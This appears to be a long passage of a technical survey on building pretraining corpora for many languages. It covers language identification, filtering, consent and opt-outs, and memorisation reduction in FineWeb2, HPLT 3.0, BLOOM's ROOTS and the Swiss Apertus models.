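For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues built a pipeline that adjusts to each language. They tested their choices in nine languages by training small models on differently processed text and comparing the scores. They class two of the nine, Swahili and Telugu, as low-resource.

Penedo and colleagues start their pipeline with GlotLID, a language identifier that covers 1,880 languages. Many popular identifiers cover no more than about 200, according to *CommonLID* (2026), and their training text often comes from clean sources such as Wikipedia that differ greatly from the rest of the web. GlotLID also has labels for unknown scripts and common kinds of junk, so a garbled PDF need not be labelled as a real language such as Varhadi. In the tests, GlotLID did slightly worse on the lower-resource languages than an older identifier with 176 labels. The team accepted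 this because the older tool couldn't recognise most small languages.

Each language then gets its own confidence cut-off. With GlotLID, a uniform cut-off of 0.7 would remove 3% of the text labelled Arabic and at least 70% of the text labelled Swahili. The team's formula sets the Swahili cut-off at 0.3, which still removes 64%. The model trained on the remaining text scored 10.9% on the tests, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all of it, presumably because much of the removed text wasn't Swahili. A cut-off of 0.544 raised the score to 11.6%. So a filter that removes most of the text labelled as a small language may be removing very little text that is actually in that language.

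The pipeline removes duplicates across all crawls at once but records how many copies each page had. Pages with a moderate number of copies were the best, while the quality filters removed a larger share of the pages with no duplicates and of those with the most. The team therefore put some pages back into the corpus several times, up to ten for the best group, in a step called rehydration.

The quality filters were the hardest part to adapt, since their settings came from English. A limit on average word length, for example, has to be higher for German and lower for Chinese. For two of the three groups of filters, the English settings were unusable because, in at least one language, either a filter would have removed over three-quarters of the text or the settings would have removed nothing. The team compared several ways of converting the settings, training 207 models to choose a method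 for each group. One method sets each limit so that the rule removes the same share of text in the new language as it does in English. BLOOM's developers instead had native speakers set such limits.

Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested. Some corpora that specialists had built for a single language did better than FineWeb2. The detailed results for each step of the pipeline cover six languages, all with medium or high resources, so they are weak evidence about small languages.

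For low-resource languages, the team added a word filter like the one for Nigerian Pidgin. In about a third of 1,900 languages, over 10% of the documents contained none of the language's distinctive words. Native speakers then labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages so the team could measure how well the filter worked.

| Language | Correct before | Correct after | Real text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
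| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter made the Bavarian corpus usable. It made the Gilaki corpus 13 times as accurate, but almost three-quarters of the documents were still not in Gilaki. It hardly helped with Moroccan Arabic, because the text used to train the language identifier represented that language poorly.

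Even correct text may be narrow. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, 70% get more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many of these corpora have fewer than 20 documents. A model trained on one of them might learn to write scripture, but its training text would contain hardly any everyday language.

### What speakers found in HPLT 3.0

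HPLT is a European academic consortium whose third release covers 198 combinations of language and script. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team drew the release's 30 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and older crawls by the Internet Archive. The team extended the language identifier's training text for four languages, including Asturian and Paraguayan Guarani. It also removed near-copies across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, which would have taken too much computation.

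This second change mattered most in small and medium-sized languages. In the previous release, the same Wikipedia pages had probably come in again with each crawl, and Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. In the new release, Wikipedia supplies that much in only seven. The average share of unique text segments rose from 52% to 73%.

Native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages, usually a few hundred documents per language. Most samples had very few documents in the wrong language. But in the Bosnian corpus, between 66% and 75% of documents were in the wrong language, mostly Serbian, and in the Asturian corpus, between 19% and 31% were, often Spanish. FineWeb2 may have a similar problem, since it lists 21 million Bosnian documents and only 6 million Croatian ones, though Croatian has more speakers. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so similar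 that a short page may not contain enough text for an identifier to tell them apart. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) describes a newer version of HPLT's identifier that is meant to be better at distinguishing closely related languages.

Oepen and colleagues also trained models in nine languages to compare their corpus, HPLT 3.0, with others. They had to drop Basque and Galician because scores on the available tests didn't rise steadily during training. Someone developing a Basque model therefore can't rely on these tests to choose between two filters. In the other seven languages, HPLT 3.0 came second to MADLAD-400, an older and much smaller corpus from Google, and the team could not yet explain why.

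Another encouraging result for Basque comes from a small model the team trained on its Basque text alone. Given pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the model ranked the grammatical sentence higher in 97.4% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for a multilingual Google model trained on mC4. But the test had only 273 pairs, so the difference is about seven pairs, and the Google model was also trained on about 100 other languages.

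### Machine translation and poor Wikipedias

Machine-translated text is harder to remove than text in the wrong language. A translated page has the right letters, common words and complete sentences, so it can pass every filter described so far. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The poor quality of the translations suggested that machines had made them. Such text made up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages, and much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages translated in bulk.

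A model trained on machine-translated text can learn the translation program's mistakes as normal usage. Human readers don't reliably catch machine translation either. HPLT's readers marked "very obvious" machine translation and other odd text as unnatural, but one Czech reader marked 34% of documents this way and another only 1%.

Some developers now use machine translation on purpose. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Martins and colleagues (2026) translated 100 billion tokens of good English web text into 36 European languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. For many of the smaller languages, this is now the largest open corpus for pretraining. Its provenance is much clearer than that of translated spam, because users know which programs made it and from what. Its topics still come from English-language websites, so it can add fluency and general knowledge but not much local knowledge.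 Oepen and colleagues, who released a similar corpus, found early results encouraging but called for more research into the risks.

Wikipedia causes a different problem because developers trust it. They use it to train language identifiers and to work out which words are common in a language. Penedo and colleagues noticed that their pipeline had labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. That is more than all the German in the finished FineWeb2, and most of it was English and German.

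The pipeline's check for common words should have caught the English text labelled as Dagbani, but its list of common Dagbani words was full of English ones. The list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles were still in English because editors of small Wikipedias often copy articles from the English edition to translate later. The language identifier may have mislabelled English as Dagbani because it was trained on the same articles. After the team removed the English articles and made a new list, the filter discarded over 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

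### Languages without a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier needs many labelled examples, and most languages have none. For these languages, developers use cruder methods or leave the text as it is. For harmful content, Penedo and colleagues describe only a blocklist of adult websites, which works in any language but doesn't catch abuse on ordinary sites. mC4 excludes pages that contain banned words. This requires a word list for each language, and these lists have the same faults as the English one used for C4.

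It is unclear how much harmful text gets through. In the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, volunteers marked about one in 700 sentences in OSCAR as offensive, and fewer in mC4. But in one of the translation datasets, over 10% of the sampled sentences in each of 11 languages were pornographic. HPLT's readers found pornography in less than 2% of documents in most languages, but they did not count abuse.

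A developer could borrow an abuse classifier from a related language, or translate each page into English and score the translation. Both are risky because English classifiers already mislabel some dialects of English as abusive. Without a reliable classifier, it is also hard to measure how often the finished model produces abusive text, so the developer would have to pay speakers to read its output.

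### Collecting from known websites

FineWeb2 and HPLT both start from the whole web, and nobody has asked the owners of the text for permission. Oepen and colleagues acknowledge that much of it is under copyright. HPLT claims no rights in the text, makes users responsible for complying with the law and accepts requests to take pages down. For the Internet Archive's crawls, it also applied robots.txt retroactively. If a site's file barred crawlers from a page at any time during a crawl, which could last years, HPLT left that page out. The team argues that small and medium-sized languages have no other source of text on this scale.

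A developer who can accept less text may do better to choose the websites first. The National Library of Norway's *Målfrid 2026* corpus contains documents from 720 web domains of Norwegian state institutions. It has about 2.6 billion tokens in Norway's two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and in English, Northern Sámi, Lule Sámi and Southern Sámi. The library and the Language Council of Norway made it for the Ministry of Culture, in a project to track how much state websites use each written standard. The crawler ran from December 2025 to January 2026, obeyed robots.txt and collected PDFs and word-processor files as well as web pages.

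Choosing the sites in advance greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If one page in 1,000 on these sites were in Northern Sámi, the identifier in the earlier example would be right about half the time it labelled a page as Northern Sámi. State websites are also unlikely to contain much pornography or spam, so the lack of a Sámi toxicity classifier matters less. The identifier still has to tell the three Sámi languages apart, which is harder because they are related.

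Consent is simpler too, because the documents come from public bodies and the library distributes them under an open licence, though the documents may still name private individuals. Anyone can download the corpus and check it, but the library's catalogue entry doesn't break down the 2.6 billion tokens by language, so readers can't tell from the entry whether the Sámi part is large enough to train on.

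Målfrid is also small and narrow. HPLT 3.0 has 52 billion tokens of Norwegian, about 20 times as many as Målfrid has in all its languages. State websites contain mostly official prose, so a model trained only on Målfrid would learn Sámi mainly from reports and regulations, with little fiction or conversation. The method also works only where the state publishes in its minority languages, and there may be no such websites in Gilaki or Dagbani.

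## BLOOM: an international research collaboration documents its sources

Målfrid avoids many of the problems of web text because it is small. The BigScience workshop, which ran from May 2021 to May 2022, tried to select its sources with similar care for a far larger corpus. Its volunteers built ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They used it to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model they released in July 2022.

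National-language projects have since faced the same choices about sources, filters and permission as BLOOM, which is not itself a national-language model. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) calls BLOOM the first model of its scale to come with a comparable effort on licensing and data governance. Its writers took part in the project, but the published record largely supports their claim.

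BigScience grew out of talks between Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the two bodies behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, report that over 1,200 people registered and that 365 made contributions the team could trace. The project never became a legal entity, so it had no way to pay contributors or licensing fees. The corpus also had to be ready when the supercomputer was. The volunteers did much of the work of agreeing on rules for handling text, choosing sources and cleaning them at the same time, though ideally they would have done these steps in order.

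### Sources that participants proposed

BigScience began with eight of the world's most spoken languages and added others on the advice of language communities. According to the paper *BLOOM* (2022), any group of three or more fluent participants could then add another language if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the team processed them. The rule was meant to prevent language identification errors, but it also made the choice of languages depend on volunteers' time. The final list of 46 languages does not include German, Japanese or Russian, although people in Germany, Japan and Russia contributed to the project.

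Participants described sources in a shared catalogue before anyone downloaded the text. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes the online form they used. It had fields for the languages and regions a source covered, who owned or managed it, how to contact them, and what licence applied. If the terms were unclear, the participant had to judge whether training on the text would respect the wishes of the people who made it. Participants were also told to assume that a source contained personal data unless they had a very good reason to think otherwise.

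The team filled much of the catalogue at online events in late 2021, some run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Only 41 people submitted entries. By mid-December they had described 192 sources, and the number later reached 252. About half of the target-language labels on the entries were English or Spanish. Of the eleven participants who answered a survey afterwards, six had added sources only in languages they spoke natively or at an advanced level, but three had added sources covering almost all the project's languages, most of which they didn't know.

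Some sources were existing datasets that the team could download. For websites, the team looked up the addresses in 18 Common Crawl releases and took the stored pages, a method it called pseudo-crawling. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team started with 614 sites, got text from 539, and then dropped those that yielded less than two megabytes.

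The number of sites that remained for each language depended heavily on who took part. Spanish had 108 and English 22, while Arabic and Portuguese had one each. A few suggestions could also make a large difference to a small language. Five websites supplied 109 megabytes of Swahili, nearly half of all the Swahili in ROOTS. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has only 170 kilobytes in the whole corpus, less text than a short novel.

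Participants chose the sources that supplied 62% of ROOTS by size, but they didn't select all of that text page by page. The figure includes program code, which is about a ninth of the corpus, and ready-made datasets that other people had collected. A significant part of the Chinese text, for example, comes from WuDao, a corpus that its makers had taken from the web.

### Web text and the speakers who set the filters

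The other 38% came from OSCAR, one of the Common Crawl corpora that Kreutzer and colleagues audited. BigScience used it because other large models relied on web text, and leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. The team also needed more text, since its chosen sources fell about a third short of the amount required to make good use of its computing time.

The team took OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters: Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish, Urdu and Vietnamese. ROOTS therefore has no OSCAR text in the African languages of the Niger-Congo family, such as Swahili and Yoruba. Excluding it kept out the junk that web crawls contain in small languages, but ROOTS has only 0.4 gigabytes of text in these African languages combined.

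The filters were meant to keep text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar. They removed pages that were very short, had too many special characters or had a low language identification score. They also removed pages with too few function words, such as "the" and "of" in English, because lists of search terms contain hardly any. Another filter used a small model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles to find text that didn't resemble natural language. Speakers set its cut-offs leniently so that pages didn't have to read like Wikipedia to be kept.

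One of the repetition filters shows what there was to set. A program counts every run of *n* characters in a page. Let *N* be the number of different runs, and *k* the square root of *N*, rounded down. Then

repetition score = occurrences of the *k* most common runs / occurrences of all runs

The text "ok ok good ok" has 11 runs of three characters, counting spaces. Nine of them are different, so *k* is 3. The three most common runs occur twice, twice and once, so the score is 5/11, or about 45%. If the program counted only the most common run, short pages would score too high, because one run is a larger part of a short text. Making *k* grow with the number of different runs corrects for this. Native speakers chose the run length and the highest acceptable score for their language.

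They did so with a program that displayed sample pages and showed how each setting changed them. The team used a similar program to check the text from chosen websites, and found that a filter was deleting whole articles from one news site. The filter removed any line that appeared on several pages, on the assumption that it belonged to a menu or an advertisement. The site had changed its web addresses between crawls, so the same articles appeared more than once. When the team removed the duplicate addresses before running the filter, the site yielded 134 megabytes of text instead of 7.

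### A narrower list of words

The filter for pornography was the one most like the C4 blocklist, and the team designed it very differently.

| | C4 blocklist | ROOTS word filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it removes a page | One listed word appears anywhere | Listed words make up too large a share of the text |
| Who chose the words | Makers of a search engine's autocomplete | Native speakers, who cut down existing lists |
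| Words with medical or everyday uses | Some, including "sex" | Speakers told to remove them |
| Insults, and words for race or sexual orientation | Some slurs | Speakers told to remove them |
| Pages removed | Under 8% | About 1% in each language |

The two removal rates come from different web text, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the new rules would probably have kept many of the pages on health and same-sex marriage that C4 excluded. Laurençon and colleagues give removal rates by language, not dialect, so it's unclear whether writers of minority dialects also did better.

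The narrower list can let through hateful pages that contain no pornographic words. When Piktus and colleagues searched ROOTS for "Two Muslims", they found that many of the OSCAR passages mentioned violence or terrorism, while mentions in Wikipedia and on the chosen websites were more varied. They also prompted BLOOM ten times with the opening words of a story about two Muslims, and four of the continuations mentioned guns or death. Ten continuations are too few to measure a rate, but they show that the problem remained.

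Together, the filters removed 17.2% of the English documents in OSCAR, 5.2% of the Basque ones and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. The Bengali text may have been worse, or the settings may have been stricter. The paper's list of contributions includes one native speaker who helped choose the Bengali settings and another person who supplied the function words, so one person's judgement of what counts as a bad page could have determined whether a large part of the Bengali web text was kept. Someone who can read the language is still a better judge than a rule carried over from English, but a second reader for each language would have shown how much judgements varied.

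### Personal data

The team removed personal data from the OSCAR text by searching for patterns. It masked e-mail addresses, social media handles, IP addresses, and long numbers such as phone and credit card numbers. It accepted that this would sometimes mask harmless text.

Volunteers had also built a more ambitious tool that could look for people's names in over 100 languages. It translated each sentence into another language, looked for names in both versions and compared the results. The team didn't use it on ROOTS because the corpus was very large, nobody could fully assess what the tool would do to the text, and the supercomputer deadline was close.

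Names therefore stayed in the training text. The team applied masking only to the OSCAR text, which it considered the greatest privacy risk, so e-mail addresses from the websites that participants proposed probably stayed in too. Yet participants had marked more than half of the catalogue's early entries as containing some personal data, and only 13% as containing none.

### A plan for text with many owners

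While some volunteers collected text, others designed a permanent system for managing it. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) propose a network of organisations in different countries instead of a single owner of the whole corpus. The table applies the organisations' roles to the bakery story.

| Role | What it involves | In the example |
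|---|---|---|
| Rightsholder | Deciding whether to share the text | The publisher, for the article; the baker, for her personal data |
| Provider | Bringing text into the network and setting terms | The publisher, or a library that archives websites |
| Host | Keeping the text as its custodian, controlling access and deleting items on request | A Dutch research library |
| Modeller | Using the text for research or training | A university team |
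| Stewardship organisation | Offering standard contracts and a place to settle common rules | An international body |
| Helper | Giving legal advice or speaking for people affected | A lawyer or a Frisian advocacy group |

Contracts connect these roles. The provider tells the host what the text may be used for, and the host must pass those limits on to every modeller, along with any of its own. Modellers may not give copies to anyone else. The contract may also require them to fetch a fresh version after a set time.

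This last condition would make a removal request effective. If the baker finds the article and objects, the host checks her request under local law and deletes the article, and the modellers lose it when they next replace their copies. Jernite and colleagues want hosts all over the world partly to make such requests easier, because a host in the baker's own country is more likely to work under the same law and share her idea of what is private.

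Under this system, researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment exactly if the corpus has changed since. Deleting a story from the host's copy also does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

BigScience carried out only part of the plan. *BLOOM* acknowledges that there was too little time before training to fully establish the international organisation. The project did draft a standard agreement between hosts and providers, ask some providers for permission, and keep sources separate until the last stages of processing so that it could handle each according to its circumstances. Hugging Face hosted the collection. Piktus and colleagues write that the governance structure operated only during the workshop.

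### What the public could see

ROOTS consists of 498 component datasets. BigScience released 223 of them, after considering each one's licence, its privacy risks and any agreement with its custodian. Users of the released part had to commit to BigScience's ethical charter. Researchers who needed the rest could apply for access by describing their project. The team also published the names of its sources and its filtering code, with the settings for each language. On the ladder of disclosure from the first section, BigScience gave everyone the source list and code, and gave some people access to the full text.

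In 2023 the ROOTS Search Tool made the whole corpus searchable, including the components that BigScience had not released. Users could search for an exact phrase or for passages on a similar subject. The tool returned extracts of up to 128 words, which made it impractical to rebuild the corpus from them. It also masked the personal data it recognised, because the stored dataset still contained the unmasked text.

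Piktus and colleagues used the tool to check the project's own documentation. They found Danish and Ukrainian text, although neither language is on the official list. They also found a news article that had lost its opening paragraphs during processing, an error that would have been hard to predict from reading the filtering code. Other researchers used the tool to show that a common language test was unsuitable for BLOOM because the test was in the training text.

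The tool worked less well for people looking for themselves in the data. Exact searches had to match capitalization and punctuation, so they could miss a name. The tool linked to the original web page only for the chosen websites, because the records for other sources were inconsistent.

Hugging Face's *roots-search* tool has also been unreliable. At one point its discussion page showed the tool as paused, and a user had asked whether it was down for good. Another copy of the Hugging Face page shows a runtime error beside code that nobody had changed for about three years. If outsiders can check a corpus only through a website, they can no longer check it when nobody maintains the site.

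### How far consent went

BigScience wanted people to control how their text was used, but for most of ROOTS nobody asked their permission. *BLOOM* states that the team sought explicit permission from specific providers "whenever possible", and gives as examples the French newspaper *Le Monde* and S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers managed by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute is an American research organisation whose staff included BigScience contributors. In both cases the team dealt with an organisation. The institute's permission covers its collection, but it doesn't show that the papers' authors agreed to their work being used to train a language model. BigScience had no money for licences, so it could only use text whose owners would give it away.

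In the catalogue of December 2021, about 37% of entries had an open licence or were in the public domain. Participants had recorded no licence information for another 37%, and some of the rest were under copyright or open only to research or non-commercial use. These figures count entries, some of which are organisations rather than texts, so they don't give the share of ROOTS under each kind of licence.

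A software bug limited the code that the BLOOM team took from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to files under the GPL. The team would not have chosen this restriction. The GPL is a share-alike software licence, the kind that cautious developers avoid.

No agreement covered the text from OSCAR, or the text from sites that entered ROOTS only because a participant proposed them and Common Crawl had already copied them. A participant's choice may have made the text better and easier to trace, but it did not give the project the publisher's permission. Laurençon and colleagues admit that using Common Crawl was in tension with the project's values of consent and privacy, and that it is "next to impossible" to identify everyone who wrote such text and ask them.

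People who found their own writing or personal details through the search tool could flag the result and explain their objection, but they had no assurance that anyone would remove the text. Piktus and colleagues describe the flags as mainly a basis for future research. They add that later projects using the same hosts and agreements could act on them, but by then the workshop was over and BLOOM was already trained. Being able to search the corpus and flag text was more than most developers offered in 2023, but well short of the removal rights that Jernite and colleagues had proposed.

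### What later projects kept

BigScience's direct successor is BigCode, which builds models that write computer code. The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, presents BigCode as a case study in open governance and describes the project's data collection and management plan. BigCode thus continued BigScience's practice of publishing how it obtained and managed its text, and did so for code, where BigScience's own licensing had gone wrong.

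Makers of large web corpora still think each language needs its own filter settings, but they have mostly stopped asking speakers to choose them. Penedo and colleagues calculate FineWeb2's settings from the text itself, which let them cover more than 1,000 languages, whereas BigScience had found people to set web filters for only 13. HPLT's speakers read samples only of the finished corpus, which takes less of their time, but the filters have already removed text by then.

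Both projects chose open distribution instead of the network of hosts and contracts. Outsiders can therefore check far more of their data than they could of ROOTS, but a page deleted on request remains in copies people have already downloaded.

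## Switzerland: Apertus uses the open web and removes sites that opted out

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In July 2026 they released version 1.5, which they trained on images and sound as well as text.

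BigScience chose much of its text source by source, whereas the Apertus team started from existing web corpora, mainly FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. The team then removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and that about 40% of the text was not in English.

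The team chose very little of this text for being Swiss. It collected Swiss court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and texts in Romansh, the smallest of the country's four official languages, but left them out to keep pretraining as neutral as possible. Even so, the first version of Apertus translated between German and six written varieties of Romansh better than Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters.

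### Deleting sites from past crawls

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) points out that Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file only at the time of each crawl, so a later opt-out does not remove the site's pages from older releases.

The Apertus team applied the newer rules to the older text, in five steps:

1. Rank web domains by how much text they supply to FineWeb and FineWeb2, and take the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
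2. Download each domain's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. Look in the file for blocks on crawlers that collect AI training text, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, or on all crawlers at once.
4. If the file blocks at least one of them, delete the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013.
5. If there is no file, or the site is offline, keep the pages.

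Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that excluding sites that opted out removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. It reduced one English corpus from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion.

The fourth step makes a substantial difference. In the team's count of blocked pages, 82% of the English documents came from sites that blocked GPTBot and 64% from sites that blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. For other languages, the figures were 75% and 50%. A developer who honoured only CCBot blocks would therefore have kept about a third of these English documents and half of the others. The count covers far less text than the filter removed, so it presumably describes a sample.

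The same step also deletes some text whose owners may not have minded its use in training. A site might block ByteDance's crawler, which is on the list, only because the crawler was overloading its server. The Apertus team would still delete all of that site's pages, although the owner had said nothing about a Swiss research project.

The developers say they designed the filters to respect site owners who later opted out and to meet the EU AI Act's rules on training data. They also object to models whose makers publish the weights but reveal little about the training text.

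### Who opts out

Before 2023, few sites tried to keep AI developers out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains whose text is in C4 and two similar corpora. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file to track how the rules changed between 2016 and April 2024. The table gives the share of tokens from sites that completely blocked at least one of the AI companies or web archives in the study.

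| Tokens from | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

The sharp rise began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google announced the names that sites could use to block their AI crawlers. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens would be off limits by April 2025. The 8% that the Swiss researchers measured in English text in January 2025 fits that forecast. However, they used a different corpus and list of crawlers, so the two figures don't give an exact rate of growth.

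Large sites opt out far more often than small ones. On average, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt files, compared with 3.4% of domains picked at random. Large sites are more likely to sell advertising or subscriptions, so they have more to lose, and they are more likely to employ someone who knows about AI crawlers such as GPTBot. In the multilingual text for Apertus, most of the text removed was in the major European languages. Speakers of smaller languages may object less to AI training, or fewer of their website owners may know how to opt out, but the counts don't show which.

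Even site owners who object can fail to block the crawler they intended, because they have to name each crawler separately or block them all, including search engines. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked one or both of two crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own, but not ClaudeBot, which it does use. Of these three names, the Apertus list contains only ClaudeBot, so Apertus would miss such a site unless the site also blocked another crawler on the list, such as GPTBot.

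### What honouring opt-outs costs

If opted-out sites hold much of the best text, leaving them out should make a model worse. Fan and colleagues tested this before the first Apertus release. All seven researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had a stake in the result, but they published their design and scores in detail.

Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, taken from an English corpus of educational web pages. The first model's training text included the sites that had opted out, and the second's excluded them. For the third, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry opting out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens. They then evaluated the models on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

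The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, the one trained without opted-out sites 42.8%, and the one trained without news 42.6%. Fan and colleagues conclude that honouring opt-outs reduces a model's general knowledge by almost nothing.

The individual scores are noisier than these averages suggest. The second model's lead comes from a single test with two options per question, on which it scored 57.5% to the first model's 52.2%. Without that test, the first model has the higher average, 41.4% to 41.1%. On another test, with five options per question, both scored about 20%, which is no better than guessing. So the experiment rules out a large loss for small models, but it could easily have missed a loss of half a percentage point. The researchers acknowledge that larger models absorb more from their training text and might lose more when some of it is missing.

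On a separate test of factual knowledge, however, the model trained without opted-out sites was worse at questions about facts in tables and lists. It was also more easily fooled by false statements that people had written to mislead language models.

In another experiment, they took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites and trained it on 100 billion more. They put some of those sites back into the added text, one subject at a time.

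| Blocked sites put back | Questions on biomedical research | Claims about health and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Medicine | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Maths and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |

Only the medical sites made a consistent difference. The nine sites, which include WebMD and BioMed Central, hold about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the ten news sites. The researchers added the text in its natural proportion, so medical pages still made up only about 0.2% of the last stage. Either these pages are unusually useful or part of the gain is luck. In a shorter version of the experiment, the same pages raised one of the two scores by 0.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4.

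A hospital that wants a model for its own staff has reason to take the medical result seriously, and the hospital could ask those nine publishers for a licence. Losing the news sites seems to matter less because other sites repeat the same facts.

It is hard to tell from the finished Apertus models how much removing opted-out sites affects performance. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 69.6%, compared with 87.5% for Llama 3.3, but the two models differ in almost everything about their training. OLMo 2, an American model with fully open training data and less than half as many parameters, also scored higher than Apertus, at 77.9%.

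### Personal data and toxic pages

A robots.txt file lets a site's operator opt out, but not the people described on its pages. The team's main protection for those people is a program that searches for personal data and replaces each e-mail address, IP address and IBAN (international bank account number) with a marker. The program skips mathematical text and program code, where such patterns often match something harmless.

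This list is shorter than BigScience's, which included phone numbers, and both leave names in the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call theirs a best effort for hundreds of terabytes of data.

To find toxic pages, the team trained classifiers for nine languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. An existing multilingual model first converts each page into a list of numbers that represent its content. A small network for the page's language then uses these numbers to estimate how likely the page is to be toxic. The team trained these networks on texts scored for violence and abuse, and for bias over race, gender and sexuality, religion or disability. Very few of these texts scored above zero in any category, so the team treated all that did as toxic.

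The team then dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. A fixed share is simple to apply and stops a badly adjusted classifier from deleting most of the text in a language, but it doesn't depend on how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the Dutch pages were toxic, even a perfect classifier would remove four harmless pages for every toxic one, and if 10% were toxic, it would leave half of the toxic pages in.

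The filter also covers less of the corpus than the list of languages suggests. The team exempted two English collections of educational pages, reasoning that the classifiers that selected the pages for educational value had already filtered them. Those two collections supplied all the general English web text in three of the larger model's five training stages, which account for 8 of its 15 trillion tokens. The filter has no classifier for Romansh or about 1,800 other languages.

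The developers filtered the text before training partly because anyone can download Apertus and train it further, which can undo any safety training done at the end.

### The Goldfish loss

A model can also harm a publisher by reproducing its articles word for word. To prevent this, the team changed how it trained the model on the text left after filtering.

In ordinary training, a program measures the error of each of the model's predictions, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed the Goldfish loss in 2024. It leaves out the error on a small share of the tokens. Suppose that the training text contains this sentence, with each word as one token:

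| Token | The | bakery | will | close | in | March | after | 41 | years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error count? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The model still receives "March" as input when it predicts "after", but training never corrects its prediction of "March" itself. If it is later given the start of the article, it has to predict the month from general patterns it learned about bakeries and months. If it writes "June", the text that follows is more likely to differ from the original.

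As a formula, let *G*ᵢ be 1 if the error on token *x*ᵢ counts and 0 if it doesn't, and let |*G*| be the number of tokens that count. Then

loss = −(1/|*G*|) × Σ *G*ᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

With every *G*ᵢ equal to 1, this is the ordinary loss.

The program has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears. If it skipped "March" in one copy and "years" in the next, the model could learn the whole sentence from the two copies together. The program therefore bases the choice on the text itself. It multiplies the identity numbers of 50 neighbouring tokens and uses the result to look up a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed table of random numbers, so the same 50 tokens always give the same number. It skips the token if that number is below 1/50.

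On average, this skips one token in 50, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. A passage of 500 tokens would contain about ten skipped tokens. If the model predicted each one correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

The Goldfish loss does not train the model to predict 2% of the tokens, which could have made it less capable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the Goldfish loss and found similar scores at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the Goldfish model did slightly better on nearly every test. These pairs are also the best evidence that the method works, because the models in each pair differed only in the loss. The Goldfish models reproduced far less of their training text, though the largest one still reproduced slightly more of the passages that appeared most often in training.

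The Apertus team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training text between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The score was the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated English texts share many common words, so even a passage the model has never seen scores well above zero.

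In tests where the larger model chose tokens with some randomness, unseen passages scored 0.175 on average, and passages it had seen 128 times scored 0.180. Scores were similarly low when it always chose the most likely next token, but this was partly because it tended to fall into repetitive loops. The tests with randomness avoided these loops, so they are more convincing.

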